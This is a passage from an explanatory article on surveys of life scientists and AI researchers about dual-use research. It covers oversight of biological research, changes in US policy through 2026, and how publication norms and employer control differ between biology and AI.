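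The survey modestly supports this argument. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents who did dual-use work rated greater federal oversight 2.5 on average, compared with 2.7 for other researchers, and restrictions on access to agents 2.9, compared with 3.2. Scientists in industry, where secrecy is normal, were more willing than academics to restrict publication (2.7 compared with 2.4). The committee reported no difference between employers on these policies, although this gap is as large as those it did report between types of research.

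These gaps are all small, however, and people who do dual-use work may oppose a rule because they know it would not help. Researchers who did no dual-use work had much less to lose, but on average they also opposed greater federal oversight. Self-interest can explain some of the differences between groups, but it is a poor explanation for why most groups opposed greater oversight.

The main evidence against the interest-group argument comes from Victoria Sutton, a law professor at Texas Tech University, whose findings appear in the National Academies' report. In 2008 Sutton surveyed 509 lead researchers at the NIH's regional centres for biodefence. Of the 201 who replied, 93.4 percent agreed that the government should regulate select agents. Sutton's earlier regional survey had found similar agreement. Sutton took this agreement as evidence against a perception among policymakers that biodefence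 researchers opposed the rules merely because they disliked being regulated.

The 2008 result is good evidence against the claim that scientists reject all outside control, but it shows little else. Agreeing that anthrax should be subject to some regulation concedes little, and the committee said in a footnote that the result did not reflect satisfaction with how the rules worked in practice. Sutton surveyed people who had stayed in the field, so he missed anyone who had left because of the regulations. The select-agent rules govern materials, so the result doesn't show whether the same researchers would let a reviewer stop an experiment.

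Even well-meaning scientists may be unable to judge the risks. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid, cited by Holtcamp, pointed out that scientists generally have no training in security studies. An Australian team published a method for making mousepox kill mice that normally resist it, and someone could perhaps apply the same technique to smallpox. Neither the team nor the journal's editors had access to classified information on who might have smallpox. This lack of training and information is a serious problem for the survey's most popular measure, initial evaluation by the investigator, because later reviewers see only what the investigator flags. Among respondents whose work fell into the seven categories, 30 percent did not consider it dual-use.

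### The committee's recommendations

The committee recommended no new regulation. On oversight and education, it proposed continuing the discussion among life scientists, giving them guidance on what to do about possible misuse, defining more clearly which research is of concern, and having journals and societies publicise their policies and codes better. This last step would have helped less than it appears to, because few journals had such policies.

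The committee also wanted studies of whether existing educational programmes worked, and efforts to extend those programmes to other countries. It asked for new surveys of US life scientists with higher response rates and a way to check for bias, and for comparable surveys abroad.

### US oversight since the survey

The US government took nearly five years to act on the NSABB's 2007 proposal. In 2011 two research teams submitted papers showing how to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. The NSABB unanimously advised the journals to leave out key details, then reversed itself a few months later. One of its members, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that no agency had been willing to distribute the details to those who needed them. Another obstacle, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, was a 1985 directive under which fundamental research is either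 open or classified. These obstacles made it hard to restrict publication, which few respondents had supported in 2007.

On 29 March 2012, during this dispute, the White House issued a policy for federally funded research on 15 agents and toxins. Funding agencies had to look for projects that might produce any of seven effects, a list closely based on the NSABB's categories, and researchers on those projects had to write plans to reduce the risk. A 2014 policy gave research institutions a role in the review, and guidance in 2017 covered potential pandemic pathogens.

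A 2024 policy combined and replaced these. COGR, an association of US research institutions, wrote that it "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order that month called for a new one and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters a biological agent in ways that could make it more harmful.

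The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which appeared on 20 July 2026, replaces all four earlier documents and leaves the select-agent rules in place. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes that closely match the categories in the 2007 questionnaire. An experiment with one of these outcomes falls under the ban if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. The policy does not ban purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved.

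Several measures from the survey are now conditions of funding. Investigators must evaluate their own proposals and attest to the result in writing, institutions must provide annual training, and a local panel must assess any project that might qualify as dangerous. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Violations can cost a researcher or institution federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy leaves publication mostly to scientists and only suggests that journals consider stricter review. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are too broad and that the policy will impede the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

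NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency sets out its own requirements and the federal review body exists. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance under the policy. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review panels and training.

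## What later surveys of biologists and AI researchers asked

*Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) reports the closest thing to the follow-up survey that the committee had recommended, a much smaller study of biologists at one prestigious US university in January and February 2022. The paper cites the 2009 report as an example of work on scientists' support for outside policies, and focuses instead on how scientists handled risk themselves. This slightly understates the scope of the 2009 survey, which also covered nine changes to respondents' own research. But the 2009 survey included no question about what a scientist ought to do, so it had no standard against which to judge the answers.

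### Biologists measured against their own standard

Greene and colleagues e-mailed 347 people in the university's life-science departments. Participants had to work in a laboratory that directly manipulates DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Of those e-mailed, 183 responded (53 percent), compared with about 20 percent in 2007. Offering $20 gift cards probably helped raise the rate. The researchers collected e-mail addresses for the cards separately to keep the answers anonymous. They discarded 56 responses from people who finished in under four minutes or failed an attention check, which left 127.

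To keep the questionnaire short, the survey team randomly assigned each person to one of four branches. The branches covered laboratory accidents (35 people), deliberate misuse of biological material from the lab (37), the release of information that others could misuse (33), and further questions about information release (22).

In the first three branches, respondents said how often they considered the risk in their own lab's work and how often a typical scientist in their research community should consider it. They met their own standard if they considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should.

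| Risk | Faculty who met their standard | Students, postdocs and staff | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Information release | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 | 8 of 28 (29%) |

Most respondents fell short on all three risks: accidents, deliberate misuse and information release. Greene and colleagues concluded that respondents did better on accidents than on the other two, but their overall counts support this only for the comparison with deliberate misuse. Among students, postdocs and staff, the most common answer was that they had never considered misuse or information release in their lab.

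Scientists who fall short of this standard are not necessarily negligent. When respondents rated how much harm their lab could do if it were careless, 71 of 91 answered "none" or "a small amount", and only four people worked above the second of the four biosafety levels. A scientist who works with harmless organisms can believe, without contradiction, that a typical colleague should think about misuse every month and that their own work needs less attention. Greene and colleagues suspected that some respondents underestimated the risk, because most had no training in information release and rarely discussed it in the lab. They also conceded that how often scientists consider misuse is a crude measure, since it may make more sense to do so when hiring someone or planning a project than at fixed intervals.

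Seventy percent of respondents had received formal instruction on laboratory accidents, 13 percent on deliberate misuse and 7 percent on information release. In a branch of 33 people, 7 percent is about two people, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Although few had been trained on information release, 93 percent at least slightly agreed that considering it was unofficially their responsibility. This was the highest share for any of the three risks, compared with 71 percent for accidents.

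They also expected information risks to become harder to deal with as a project went on. On a five-point scale, the average burden was 2.4 at the design stage, 2.6 during data collection and 3.3 during writing and publication. This could help explain why most of the restraint in the 2009 survey came before publication, since dropping an idea wastes much less work than withholding a finished paper.

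Greene and colleagues argued that the people who did not respond were probably even less engaged with these risks, so a higher response rate would not have shown more engagement. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Although the survey was about conduct, it measured how often people thought about a risk, not whether they changed anything as a result, so it can't show whether the 15 percent from 2007 has risen or fallen.

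An average from a single university can also be misleading if awareness varies by field. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) described discussions with 46 scientists from Swiss research institutions. Those who worked with dangerous pathogens, and some synthetic biologists, said they routinely considered misuse when planning experiments. Participants from other fields thought awareness was low among their colleagues, biosafety officers and managers. Much of this evidence is secondhand, and the participants chose to take part, but it suggests that the mix of fields in a sample could change its results considerably.

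### What machine-learning researchers would share

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 people, and 524 responded (17 percent), close to the response rate of the 2007 survey. Fifty-nine percent supported pre-publication review, meaning serious discussion, before publication, of the harm that publishing might do.

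The survey also covered which parts of a project researchers must always share. Eighty-four percent of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of the methods, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model, which others could run without building it themselves.

The 78 percent who didn't want compulsory openness may have had reasons other than misuse, such as private data or commercial value, or may have favoured sharing models in most cases but not all. The 22 percent who did want it is easy to confuse with a similar figure from 2009, when 21 percent of life scientists supported restrictions on publication.

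The main reference list of Zhang and colleagues' paper does not include the 2009 survey, so the earlier survey is best treated as a comparable case, not as a model they followed. Zhang and colleagues had a large advantage in studying nonresponse, because conference papers name their authors, and information such as where those authors work and what else they have published is usually online. They could therefore use public data to compare respondents with nonrespondents. This was impossible in the 2007 survey because it was anonymous.

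However, of two researchers with the same kind of job and similar publication records, the one more worried about misuse may be more likely to respond. The method would not detect this because it relies on public data.

### Opinions, forecasts and a few questions about practice

Most of the larger surveys of AI researchers since then have asked for predictions or opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. A check for bias in who took part found that most groups responded at similar rates. The next survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covered 2024 and again asked what researchers expected of AI's progress and effects.

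O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such surveys treat researchers as forecasters and hide how varied and uncertain their views are. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent matches the share of people who started the questionnaire. About 5 percent of those invited finished it, compared with 16 percent for the NRC–AAAS survey in 2007.

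Asked in an open question what worried them most about AI, respondents most often mentioned malicious use (10.6 percent). Two-thirds thought developers should be accountable for the effects of the AI systems they build. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source. This is compatible with the lower figure of 22 percent in Zhang and colleagues' survey, because a person can want models to be open in general without thinking that researchers must always share them. O'Donovan and colleagues also did not define "open source."

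*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, also covers opinions. When experts picked the three areas of risk that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 27 percent. None of these results shows whether anyone had changed or withheld research.

A much smaller survey came closer to that question. For *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They advertised an online form on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit between April and June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed it.

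Seventy-seven percent said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. Asked what they did to prevent misuse of their work, they most often said they did nothing (14 of 44 answers, or 31.8 percent). The next most common answer was choosing tasks that seemed hard to misuse (10 answers, or 22.7 percent). Others limited access to what they had made or added an ethics statement to their papers.

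Choosing a safer task resembles deciding against a project, one of the nine changes in the 2009 survey. But Kaffee and colleagues asked about current practice in general, so an answer could describe a habit, a single decision or an intention. Not every participant was sympathetic (one commented "Please don't ruin science"), but Kaffee and colleagues acknowledged that the survey's title and subject probably attracted people already interested in misuse. If so, the share who do nothing could be higher among NLP researchers as a whole.

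Surveys can also be checked against records of what people did. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) compares the views of 109 computer scientists with 13,867 statements in which authors disclosed their use of AI tools. Practice differed substantially from what respondents thought was necessary. The study is not about misuse, but its result gives reason not to infer conduct from opinions. A similar check would be much harder for withheld research, because there are no such statements for experiments that were never run.

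### How the surveys differ

The main differences in design are these:

| Survey | Meaning of misuse | People invited | Questions about conduct | Check on nonresponse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC and AAAS, 2007 | Bioterrorism | AAAS life scientists with known e-mail addresses | Nine changes, at any time in a career | Impossible |
| Greene and colleagues, 2022 | Deliberate misuse and information release, asked about separately | Life-science departments at one university | How often they considered risks, and training | An argument, but no test |
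| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Harm from publishing research | Authors at leading conferences | None on publication | Public data on both groups |
| Kaffee and colleagues, 2022 | Any intentional harmful use beyond the main purpose | Anyone who saw the advertisements | Steps taken to prevent misuse | Impossible |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Left to respondents | Authors of AI preprints | None on misuse | None reported |

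The definition could change the results a great deal, even between equally cautious groups. To answer yes, the 2007 respondents had to be worried about terrorists, while the NLP researchers listed surveillance by governments and companies, political manipulation and the oppression of minorities. A biologist who dropped a project because a government might abuse it should therefore have answered no, but an AI researcher who did the same would count under Kaffee and colleagues' definition.

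Kaffee and colleagues showed respondents a draft definition, and although 56 percent agreed with it, most found it too vague. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted free-text answers into categories that have a similar problem. They separated malicious use from "misuse", which they defined as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their example of misuse is a worry about AI "in the wrong hands". Combining the two categories would roughly double the apparent concern about bad actors, but would also include people who were worried about carelessness.

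Lists of authors are easier to check for nonresponse than an anonymous sample of a society's members, but they are poorly suited to studying self-censorship because they leave out anyone who published nothing during the period, including people whose employers kept all their work private. The AAAS list did not depend on recent publications, although it had many other gaps.

### Why one field's norms may not suit another

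Even a perfect survey of biologists would not show which publication rules suit AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why: published research can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on which group gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. Defenders gain little if there is no good defence or if the defence is too expensive to put in place everywhere.

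Openness is easier to justify for software flaws than for research on how to make a dangerous virus. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Some viruses, however, still have no vaccine despite efforts to develop one.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often closer to the harder case. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. Automatic detection might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. The defenders may also be large technology companies whose own researchers could have made the discovery without the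 publication.

When OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, both the company and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to these arguments, which they thought made sense for software flaws but could not be assumed to hold for AI. The same caution applies to borrowing from biology. A majority of life scientists wanted journals to have dual-use policies, but that is not evidence that similar policies would work for AI.

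Their framework also gives a reason to ask about each part of a project separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, rather than asking a single question about "restricting publication." Each part helps different people. A paper's central idea mostly helps skilled groups that could not quite have found it themselves, code helps less skilled users, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one.

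Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that their argument covers only security and leaves out the other benefits of open science, and they call their analysis of AI preliminary. Their argument is a much better case against copying another field's norms than for any particular rule about AI.

### When employers decide what to publish

Surveys of individual researchers are most useful when those researchers make the decisions. It was reasonable to assume this of most of the 2007 respondents, 71 percent of whom worked at educational institutions, but the assumption is much weaker for AI researchers at companies.

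The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The report was based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Fortune (2026), the changes included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. The changes were meant to stop competitors from benefiting.

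Worried about trade secrets, Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what external evaluators of their models could publish, according to a Reuters investigation described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

Many AI companies publish few research papers. The Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues examined 317 private AI companies valued at over $1 billion. More than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author, as Xu (2026) reported in Chinese in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, only eight had published five or more such papers. These counts exclude blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies use in place of journals, so they understate how much the companies disclose. But they show that a list of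 authors can easily miss people who work at these companies. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, even though the team had chosen preprints partly to reach researchers in companies.

Employers' control also makes the 2009 question about behaviour harder to apply to AI. A researcher whose company delayed a paper to protect its lead should answer no, because the company made the decision and its reason was not misuse. If managers gave no reason, or several, the researcher might not know how to answer. Repeating the question with "AI misuse" in place of "bioterrorism" would therefore miss much of the research that companies withhold, and could count some commercial secrecy as caution by scientists.
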